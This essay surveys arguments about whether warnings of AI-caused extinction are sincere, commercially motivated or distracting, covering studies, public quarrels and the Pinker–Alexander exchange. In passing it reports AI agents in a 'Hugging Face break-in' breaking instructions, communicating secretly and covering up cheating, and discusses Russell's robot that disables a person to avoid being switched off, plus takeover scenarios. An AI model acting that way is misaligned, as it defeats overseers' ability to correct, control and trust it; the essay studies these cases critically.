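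Much of this concerns what the belief does to people and to the technology industry, so it isn't a debunking argument. Cegłowski says that people who feel confident in preposterous conclusions after a long chain of abstract reasoning are the wrong people to run a culture. That could be true even if the conclusions were correct, and a belief can make people insufferable and still be accurate. MIRI remarks that nobody would set the nuclear safety budget based on their opinion of Leo Szilard's temperament.

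His defence of the outside view is more challenging. He imagines robed strangers coming to the door and saying that a UFO will arrive in two years. They live in a remote compound and speak in unison, but after an hour their case seems irrefutable. Cegłowski thinks the householder should still refuse to join. He borrows a point from Scott Alexander, who as a young man read one crank history after another and found each convincing, although they contradicted one another. Alexander concluded that his own feeling of being convinced was poor evidence that a theory was true.

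MIRI replies that appearances matter little once a listener has heard the arguments, such as why one odd-looking person expects human-level AI and why another expects UFOs. This is right for a listener who can tell good arguments from bad ones, but Cegłowski's householder can't. MIRI adds that a listener taking the outside view would also have rejected Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist, if he had predicted that his wheat would save a billion lives, as it is often said to have done. But a cult leader could cite Borlaug too. Someone who can't judge the arguments would probably do best to ask which parts of the case other people can test.

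In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment "given our current technology". He was wise to add that qualification, because researchers can now test some parts of the case for AI risk on real systems.

Cegłowski's own opening example also shows why an apocalyptic claim may deserve an answer. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, which Cegłowski calls "a legitimate concern". They did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. He says AI is different because the physicists understood the laws of nuclear reactions, while nobody has comparable laws of intelligence. Without such laws, confident warnings and confident reassurances are both hard to justify.

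### The ideology behind AI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attribute the warnings to a set of ideas rather than to the personalities of those who give them. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, the first of which is transhumanism. Extropians and cosmists look forward to expansion into space and new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect superintelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to Yudkowsky's community for improving reasoning. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

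*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities, to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. It says that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

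This history might help the public decide whom to trust with a powerful technology, but it can't show that the technology is harmless. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, yet their methods still work. Gebru and Torres don't conclude that AGI would be harmless either. They urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, rather than attempt a system that is supposed to do everything, and many people who fear superintelligence would agree.

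In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the label has some use. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats shared assumptions as a single creed. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

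Brennan mainly argues that the two sides disagree about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years worry about AI, and others worry more about something else. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. Whether that is right depends on the probability. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which would alarm anyone, even without a theory about future generations. A one in a billion chance amounts to eight expected deaths, which only someone who also counts trillions of possible descendants would make the world's top priority. Cegłowski says that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers is the hallmark of AI alarmism. Brennan answers that almost nobody who has reorganised their life around AI thinks the risk is that small.

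Torres, one of the two people who coined the label, has given such warnings too. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research and has written that advanced technology will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe if it keeps developing at its present rate.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a blog post from September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport also points to ideology, but he uses it to explain how AI companies behave. He says that leading companies believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race, and that people who believe this care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames that attitude for the security tests that ended in the Hugging Face break-in. He writes that the people in charge are "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably".

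Newport's explanation concerns what the companies do, and he argues separately that their fears are false. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that it may be impossible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that AI systems will work out the rest by improving themselves as a trope from the 1960s. The idea's age isn't evidence against it, but his technical claim is a rebuttal that other researchers can dispute. He had supported that claim in an earlier post, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations. Coding systems have improved greatly since then, which weakens this support.

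His account of the companies' behaviour could also worry someone who rejects his technical claim. If a superintelligence is possible, it matters a great deal whether the people trying to build one act recklessly.

### Fear as a sales pitch

The commercial explanation is probably the most popular, and it is usually called criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in an online essay to describe criticism that repeats the claims in a technology's advertising. A critic who says that a company's software can control minds has accepted the company's claim that it works and disagrees only about whether that is good. The critic does not need a bad motive to do this, but the charge of criti-hype requires evidence that the company's claim is inflated.

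The word has since gained a second meaning. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) uses it for companies that criticise their own products to make them sound powerful. Jones writes that when a new catastrophe is announced, he can't tell whether it is real "or whether an IPO lurks around the corner". Anthropic sold shares to the public the following month. The timing fits his suspicion, though the claim that a company's product might kill everyone could also frighten investors away. Jones still calls the existential threat "very real", and complains that exaggeration makes people stop listening.

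Andrew Ng described a more specific motive in an October 2023 interview with the *Australian Financial Review*, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" in the hope that governments would require licences. Small companies may be less able than large ones to afford the lawyers that a licence requires.

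James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that company leaders who warn of extinction make themselves look indispensable. In his account, their strategy is to justify enormous spending by racing to build superintelligence, and to fend off democratic oversight by claiming a unique responsibility for it. He also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

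Ng and O'Sullivan both think the warnings serve large companies, but Ng thinks the companies want strict regulation, while O'Sullivan thinks the role they claim for themselves requires "minimal regulation". Both could be right if companies want rules that burden only their rivals. But then almost anything a company says about regulation can count as proof of its bad faith. To be useful, the theory has to predict which rules the companies will support.

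One of O'Sullivan's examples fits poorly with Ng's theory. He notes that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, placed its strongest obligations on systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such a rule applies first to the companies that Ng accused. Elon Musk made a similar point when he replied to Ng that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions and "not some startup in a garage". A threshold can still hurt open-source AI if a large company releases its biggest models openly, as Meta did.

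O'Sullivan's most dramatic evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". But the directors had fired Altman over concerns about his honesty, so the episode is better evidence of who held power at OpenAI than of why people there feared extinction.

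### People who gave something up

If the warnings were only a sales pitch, one would expect them to come mainly from people with something to sell, and to stop when those people leave the business. Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng on social media that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, and called this "a data point that does not fit this conspiracy theory".

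Hinton's resignation from Google is a good answer to the claim that everyone who warns about superintelligence is trying to sell something, but a weaker answer to Ng, who had accused companies rather than Hinton. The economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws were good for business. Companies could likewise make use of Hinton's sincere fear. Hinton was also 75 when he resigned, so he gave up less than a younger employee would have.

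Commercial motives can't explain where the warnings came from, because Butler, Turing and Wiener all gave theirs before anyone had an AI company to promote. The early participant with the clearest commercial interest was Arthur Samuel, who worked for IBM and said there was nothing to fear. Commercial motives may still explain why the warnings became so prominent after 2022.

Academics are another test of whether motives explain the warnings. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski names ten researchers who took the long-term risk seriously by 2017, six of them listed under universities or research institutes. O'Sullivan would answer that universities want industry money too, and that wealthy effective altruists have paid for a good deal of safety research. He says young researchers follow the money and prestige. Those probably affect how many people study superintelligence, but the donors gave the money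 because they were already worried, so it can't be the original cause. Paying for research into a neglected danger also creates jobs for people who believe in it, whether or not the danger is real.

Sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere, though. Some followers of the American preacher William Miller gave away their possessions before 22 October 1844, the day they expected Christ to return. Ball accepts that Hubinger and others like him mean what they say, but he argues that working in the industry makes them less reliable. He points out that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong, including the optimistic ones.

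Insiders may also share a culture. They read the same books, work in the same few offices and hire one another's friends, so their opinions aren't independent. If 100 people make estimates and the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, their average is about as informative as the average of two independent estimates, or about nine if the correlation is 0.1. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI researchers, but a petition with hundreds of signatures from a few companies is weaker evidence than hundreds of independent opinions would be. Wiener and Butler are more useful here because they belonged to no such circle. Turing and Good were less independent of each other because they had worked together as codebreakers during the war.

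An essay in Prospect argues that technology companies have promoted the myth of super-smart men so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". This may well have happened, as people do come to believe what they keep saying. But if a warning counts as marketing whether or not the person giving it believes it, then no behaviour could ever count in that person's favour. Anyone who uses this explanation should say what a warning given for a good reason would look like.

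### Sceptics with something to sell

Many prominent sceptics also make money from AI. When Ng objected to licences, he had already co-founded two companies that teach people to use the technology. Aidan Gomez ran a company that sold it, Marc Andreessen invested in it, and Yann LeCun worked for Meta, which released the kind of open models Ng thought his opponents wanted to suppress. Each of them had a reason to tell the public that AI wouldn't kill anyone. Even researchers whose salaries don't depend on AI may share the motive Bengio admitted to, wanting to feel good about their work.

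A critic could therefore make the same debunking argument against the sceptics, with the same limits. It would give listeners a reason to discount Ng's personal assurance that extinction is unlikely, but it would not refute his claim that licences would crush small developers, which economists can assess by studying what licensing has done in other industries. It also would not apply to sceptics such as Emily Bender, who has no AI product to protect.

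Lawyers give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's own interest. An AI executive who says the technology is dangerous seems to be making such a statement, but the dispute is over whether the warning is really an advertisement. Ng and O'Sullivan base their arguments mainly on who stands to gain from the warnings. Internal documents and lobbying records would be better evidence, because they could show whether executives say the same things in private and whether they support rules that would cost their own companies money.

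## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to what the warnings do, whatever the motives behind them. Even sincere people could do harm if their warnings drew attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. This is the distraction argument, and it has four premises:

1. Attention and money are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of them.
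3. Work on present harms, such as biased software, surveillance and lost jobs, gets less as a result.
4. The risk of extinction is too small or too vague to justify that loss.

Researchers can study whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms without knowing anything about superintelligence. But the argument also depends on the claim that the risk of extinction is small, because people don't object when a serious danger draws attention away from a lesser problem.

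### Two statements from 2023

In June 2023, the scientific journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, in effect turned the charge of boundary-work on the people giving the warning. She told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

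Neither reason bears on whether the danger is real. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) complained that *Nature*'s editorial dismissed the risk without engaging with it. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, criticised the journal for not considering what would happen if it was wrong.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a fuller version of the argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can't study everything. Rules designed for superintelligence may also work badly for other problems. Limiting the release of open AI models, for example, might help keep a dangerous system under control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

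Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, but they object to making extinction a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They also claim that prioritising extinction may harm work on known problems but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, because a researcher who spends a year on biased software can't spend that year on superintelligence. The asymmetry holds only if work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction, as Richards and colleagues believe it does. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives them some support by describing how AI's present effects on society could make other existential risks worse. It doesn't claim that fixing those effects would keep a superintelligence under control.

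### How much attention and money extinction gets

Fairly few news articles about AI's harms mention existential risks. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. An article could count in several categories. About 7 per cent mentioned existential risks, while half mentioned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third mentioned legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination. Critics could fairly point out that fewer than 2 per cent mentioned environmental harm, which is already happening.

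Funding is a better example for the critics. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. The paper argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument. But a large donation doesn't show that anyone else lost money, because a donor worried about extinction might never have paid for research on bias. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that funding and political attention are going to safeguards that nobody can design until the dangerous machine exists.

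*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and six co-authors, looks for evidence of four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction.

| Claimed effect | What Swoboda and colleagues answer |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | Investment did soar, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry |
| It lets executives dominate policy | Executives dominate policy in many industries, and they usually play dangers down, as tobacco companies did |
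| It lets companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present embarrassments, as Google did when it withdrew a faulty image generator |
| It makes politicians legislate for the future | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks |

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction. Their examples show that present harms get some attention, but not that they get as much as they would without the talk of extinction. California's legislature also spent time passing the bill that the governor vetoed. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute.

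Some politicians have accepted the distraction argument. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

### Whether present harms lose by it

The mathematician Olle Häggström explains why talk of extinction could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. Suppose AI safety and AI ethics each get 50 units of public attention. If the total is fixed and safety gains 20, ethics falls to 30. But if alarming headlines make people more interested in AI's dangers generally, the total might rise to 150, and ethics could end up with 70 even if safety took 80. Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) cites two early attempts to find out which happens. Erich Grunewald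 found, on several measures of attention and funding, that AI ethics gained substantially in 2023, after the warnings made headlines. ChatGPT's popularity may have raised interest in both subjects, so this doesn't show that the warnings helped. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety showed more support for dealing with ethical problems.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest direct test, three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers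 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The p-values in the table are adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

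| Rating of immediate harms | Month | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the fall in May supports the distraction argument, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. Judging by the June figures, the true effect on impact probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

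This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least immediately. We can infer little from it about funding or legislation, because a person can rate both dangers as serious but a foundation can't give the same grant to both. Participants also read only five headlines on one occasion, while critics are worried about how years of coverage influence officials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation. Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

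A better test of the claim about institutions would compare later spending on present harms by funders or parliaments that took up the risk of extinction early with spending by similar ones that didn't.

### A finite pool of worry

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025), the philosophers Agar and Vilaça use the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry" to explain why talk of extinction might distract from present harms. Attention, unlike money, can't be saved or borrowed, so worrying more about one danger tends to mean worrying less about another.

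Agar and Vilaça argue that some dangers, like some endangered species, get more than their share of attention because they are charismatic. The public cares about the Siberian tiger and neglects the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. Agar and Vilaça compare Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, to the tiger. Their main example of a neglected danger is climate change, which they compare to the mole-rat because it mostly looks like bad weather to people in rich countries. They also mention workers displaced by AI.

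They distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons, such as a good film. They treat ChatGPT as evidence for worrying a bit more about superintelligence, and attribute some of the recent increase in worry to films. But they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't say how much worry would be too much. They also don't measure whether people who worry more about AI worry less about the climate, and they allow that the pool of worry might grow.

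Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that public concern isn't so limited that worry about one AI risk immediately displaces worry about another. People might still have to choose which causes to campaign for or fund. Superintelligence may also attract less attention than Agar and Vilaça think. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

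### Whether the risk is too small to matter

Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager would override every other concern, however unlikely hell is. They are right to reject that reasoning, but the warnings don't depend on it, because even eight billion deaths would be a finite harm.

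Richards and colleagues also compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could kill everyone but gets little funding because it is so unlikely. Astronomers can estimate the probability of a strike from craters and known orbits. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so their comparison depends on the low probability they need to establish.

Another objection is that people who sign warnings don't act as if they believe them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the executives who signed the extinction statement should shut down their data centres if they think current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to those executives, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop. An executive might also believe in the danger but expect a rival to carry on if they stopped.

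Richards and colleagues argue that extinction is unlikely mainly because people would have several chances to prevent it. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive, as Samuel Butler had suggested in 1863. People would become dispensable only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and power stations. People could stop at each step towards that, or when anyone planned to give AI control of weapons.

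Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints would be useless against a superintelligence, which could earn money by trading, persuade people to help it, break into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places. This follows fairly easily from their definition of superintelligence, which includes exceptional skill at planning and persuasion. But a machine that persuades people to build power stations still needs those people, which is a reason to expect a slow takeover. This dependence doesn't show that anyone would stop the takeover, especially as companies profit from automating each step.

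Swoboda and colleagues have more confidence in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence than in later ones. People who give the warnings agree, and the 2023 letter was an attempt to use that checkpoint, but no leading lab joined the pause it called for. The checkpoint depends on every developer stopping in time, as does LeCun's assurance that people just wouldn't build an unsafe design.

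The remaining argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, ignorant or malicious. On this view, society already has reasons to correct those failings, so it needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. They accept that correcting such failings would reduce many serious risks, but they doubt that every route to extinction depends on one. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender of the argument could call their lack of coordination a human failing too, but then every technological accident would count as a human failing, and the claim wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix. People might also have to study catastrophic scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

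### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics mostly study present problems such as bias, privacy and misinformation, while those in AI safety mostly study how powerful systems might escape human control. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms were more or less synonyms until he joined OpenAI in 2022 and learned that the communities "despise each other".

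The 2023 letters, which few leading figures in AI ethics signed, made the quarrel public. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), at Oxford, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and pointed out that experts had been warning about existing harms for years. Some of those experts had struggled for funding or lost their jobs after raising concerns, and they now saw newcomers get the headlines. Many leaders in AI ethics are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, according to an essay on Schneier on Security.

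Häggström, who says he mostly sympathizes with AI safety, expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He also accuses Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had called replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias, and they left out the end of the quotation, where he said that bias needed urgent attention.

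Häggström thinks the main question is whether the risk is real, and that the ethicists' arguments against it are weak. He also speculates that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. This debunking argument can't show that the ethicists are wrong. His practical suggestions are more useful. He wants the two fields to unite against people who oppose nearly all restraint on AI, and advises his own side to talk less about distant generations and more about people alive today.

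Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023; later version published as *Views on AI Aren't Binary*) that there were never just two camps. They identify one main disagreement, over how likely AI is to escape human control. Many other disputes follow from it, including how to divide money and whether to trust the other side's good faith. Ethicists and safety researchers both doubt that technology companies are committed to acting responsibly, and blame competitive pressure for some of the harm. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethicists would cooperate more readily if safety researchers admitted that talk of extinction benefits those companies, whether or not the danger is real. Brauner and Chan made a similar case for discussing both present harms and extinction in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023).

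AI safety and AI ethics researchers also tend to work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. But about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Classified by those terms, 2,874 papers were purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. These totals give no sign that safety had crowded ethics out of the conferences, though they don't measure funding.

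## How a discipline's own ideas shape its response

Many critics of the warnings are experts on a subject the warnings involve, such as minds, language, markets or robots. Each may restate the warning in the terms of their own field and then judge that version. A psychologist might hear a claim about ambition, and an economist a claim that investors have overlooked something. A critic who did this could easily refute a claim nobody had made, but could also notice a real mistake that people outside the field had missed.

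The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker called discussions of the threat from AI "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and several other subjects, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He thought participants began with a couple of assumptions and kept adding dubious ones. The economist Tyler Cowen found the passage harsh but said his own view wasn't far from it.

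### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker expressed his scepticism in the 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and in a newspaper essay adapted from it. In the essay, he considers two ways AI might annihilate people. The machines might want power, or they might kill people as a side effect of single-mindedly pursuing a goal people gave them.

His answer to the story about power comes from evolutionary psychology. Intelligence and dominance are bundled together in *Homo sapiens*, he writes, but a designed intelligence needn't have a lust for power. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made nearly the same argument in 2019 in "Don't Fear the Terminator". Our ancestors were social primates, and intelligence helped them rise in rank and leave more offspring, so evolution linked it to the drive to dominate. AI systems have no such history, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason to expect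 that drive unless somebody built it in. They accepted that AI could do harm in other ways, for example as a weapon.

Stuart Russell replied in an online debate that autumn with a toy problem about a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a person will switch it off on the way. The robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it disables the person first. A robot that picks the action with the highest expected score will therefore disable the person, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish to dominate.

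LeCun repeated that only careless engineers would leave out a penalty for hurting people, and said that engineers could add more penalties whenever they noticed a problem. In this example, any penalty above 0.01 points would be enough. Russell's robot shows that self-protection can arise without evolution, contrary to the premise Zador and LeCun had taken from biology, but it doesn't show that engineers will fail to prevent it. Whether they succeed depends on whether they can foresee the penalties they need or safely learn about them from mistakes, and neuroscience offers little help with either question.

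Pinker relies less on psychology when he answers the story about accidents. He says the story requires people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but "so idiotic" that they would give it control of everything before testing it. It also requires a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but which causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

The point about misunderstanding has held up fairly well against the oldest versions of the warning, in which a machine takes an instruction too literally, because current language models usually grasp what people mean. But a machine can understand an instruction and still not follow it. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two writers on environmental policy, describes the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents violated their instructions, used message boards to communicate secretly and covered up their cheating. A misunderstanding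 would not easily explain the cover-up.

The point about testing has held up less well, partly because of Pinker's own later writing. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that in September 2026 he admitted he hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. In 2018 he had treated such recklessness as too stupid to be believable.

In the 2018 essay Pinker also compares the fear of AI to the Y2K panic. Many old programs stored years as two digits, and experts warned that they would crash when 1999 became 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing happened, even in countries that had done little to prepare. Pinker takes this as evidence that the danger was mostly imaginary. But unprepared countries also used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed, so comparing them with prepared countries isn't a reliable test of whether the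 repairs were needed. Pinker adds that the episode doesn't show every warning of catastrophe to be a false alarm.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker's other main objection is that people who warn about superintelligence treat intelligence as a substance that a machine can have more and more of. He argued about this with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, as part of a broader exchange about OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3. Pinker and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were struck more by the model's mistakes, while Aaronson and Scott Alexander were more impressed by what it could do.

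New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a blog post sympathetic to Pinker, suggests that his view comes from the years he spent studying how people produce regular and irregular verb forms. He argued that "walked" comes from a rule and "went" from memory, so even the past tense needs two mechanisms. It would be natural for someone who had done that work to distrust the idea that a single quantity called intelligence lies behind everything a mind does. This is some of the best evidence that critics' research shapes their objections, though it is a reader's guess at Pinker's reasons.

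Psychology also supplies the opposite idea. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. The commentator Richard Hanania raised this with Pinker in an email discussion. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania writes that arguments over *g* may have primed people to imagine intelligence on a single scale that includes other species and machines. A psychologist could therefore use ideas from the field to support either view of the warnings.

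The quarrel became personal in September 2026. Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. The stakes were $5,000 against $1,000, according to the show notes of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Alexander accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people who feared AI did so because they were male, or that their unconventional lifestyles made them untrustworthy.

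In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the challenge. He called formal debates a "spectator sport" and said that bets should be about predictions people can check. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander warmly and denied having called him names. But he stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with a machine that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That is a fair defence of the word "preposterous", but it wouldn't cover a remark about somebody's lifestyle.

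In the letter, Pinker also restated the objection about intelligence, and Alexander quoted it in his reply. Pinker claimed that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that observation and experiment limit what it can know about the world, however clever it is.

Alexander concentrates on the claim about mechanisms. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if the process that made the difference continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. He thinks this argument needs no further theory of intelligence. He cites studies that found a general factor in rats, primates and birds, and one by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on very different tests. Pinker objects that machines are better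 at some things than others. Alexander replies that this is only a stage, and that if every ability keeps improving, even the weakest will eventually pass the human level. He also reminds Pinker of the spoof about supersized machines.

The evidence from AI systems is the most relevant, because a factor found in rats may not exist in machines. But the systems compared improved mainly because engineers gave them more data and computing power, so it isn't surprising that their abilities rose together. This pattern supports Alexander's forecast as long as companies keep building AI the same way. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for where.

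Pinker had made several guesses about where language models would fall short, and Alexander goes through them. In 2022 Marcus had shown that GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two, and Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander chose these examples to embarrass an opponent, but ITHome reports that Pinker concedes he underestimated how capable language models would become.

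His claim about observation and experiment doesn't depend on those guesses. Alexander notes that an OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician can do that without a laboratory, but someone designing a new disease has to find out how it behaves in living things. A superintelligence might therefore have to wait for experiments. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine works out everything in an afternoon, but a weaker one to the warnings in general, because a machine could use published results or pay people to run new experiments.

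Pinker still does not believe in AI doom. According to ITHome, he takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he proposes safety engineering, independent oversight, legal accountability and human control as remedies. He also points out the irony that many of the people driving the AI race came from the community that had warned about it.

In November, Pinker answered Alexander at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which begins by quoting "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligence covers the prairies with factories and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker points out that the forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, "about six weeks from now", though he adds that their median estimates were later. That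 year was their most likely date for the arrival of the story's advanced AI. The deaths in the passage Pinker quotes come in mid-2030, so the prediction is not as close to failing as his remark makes it sound.

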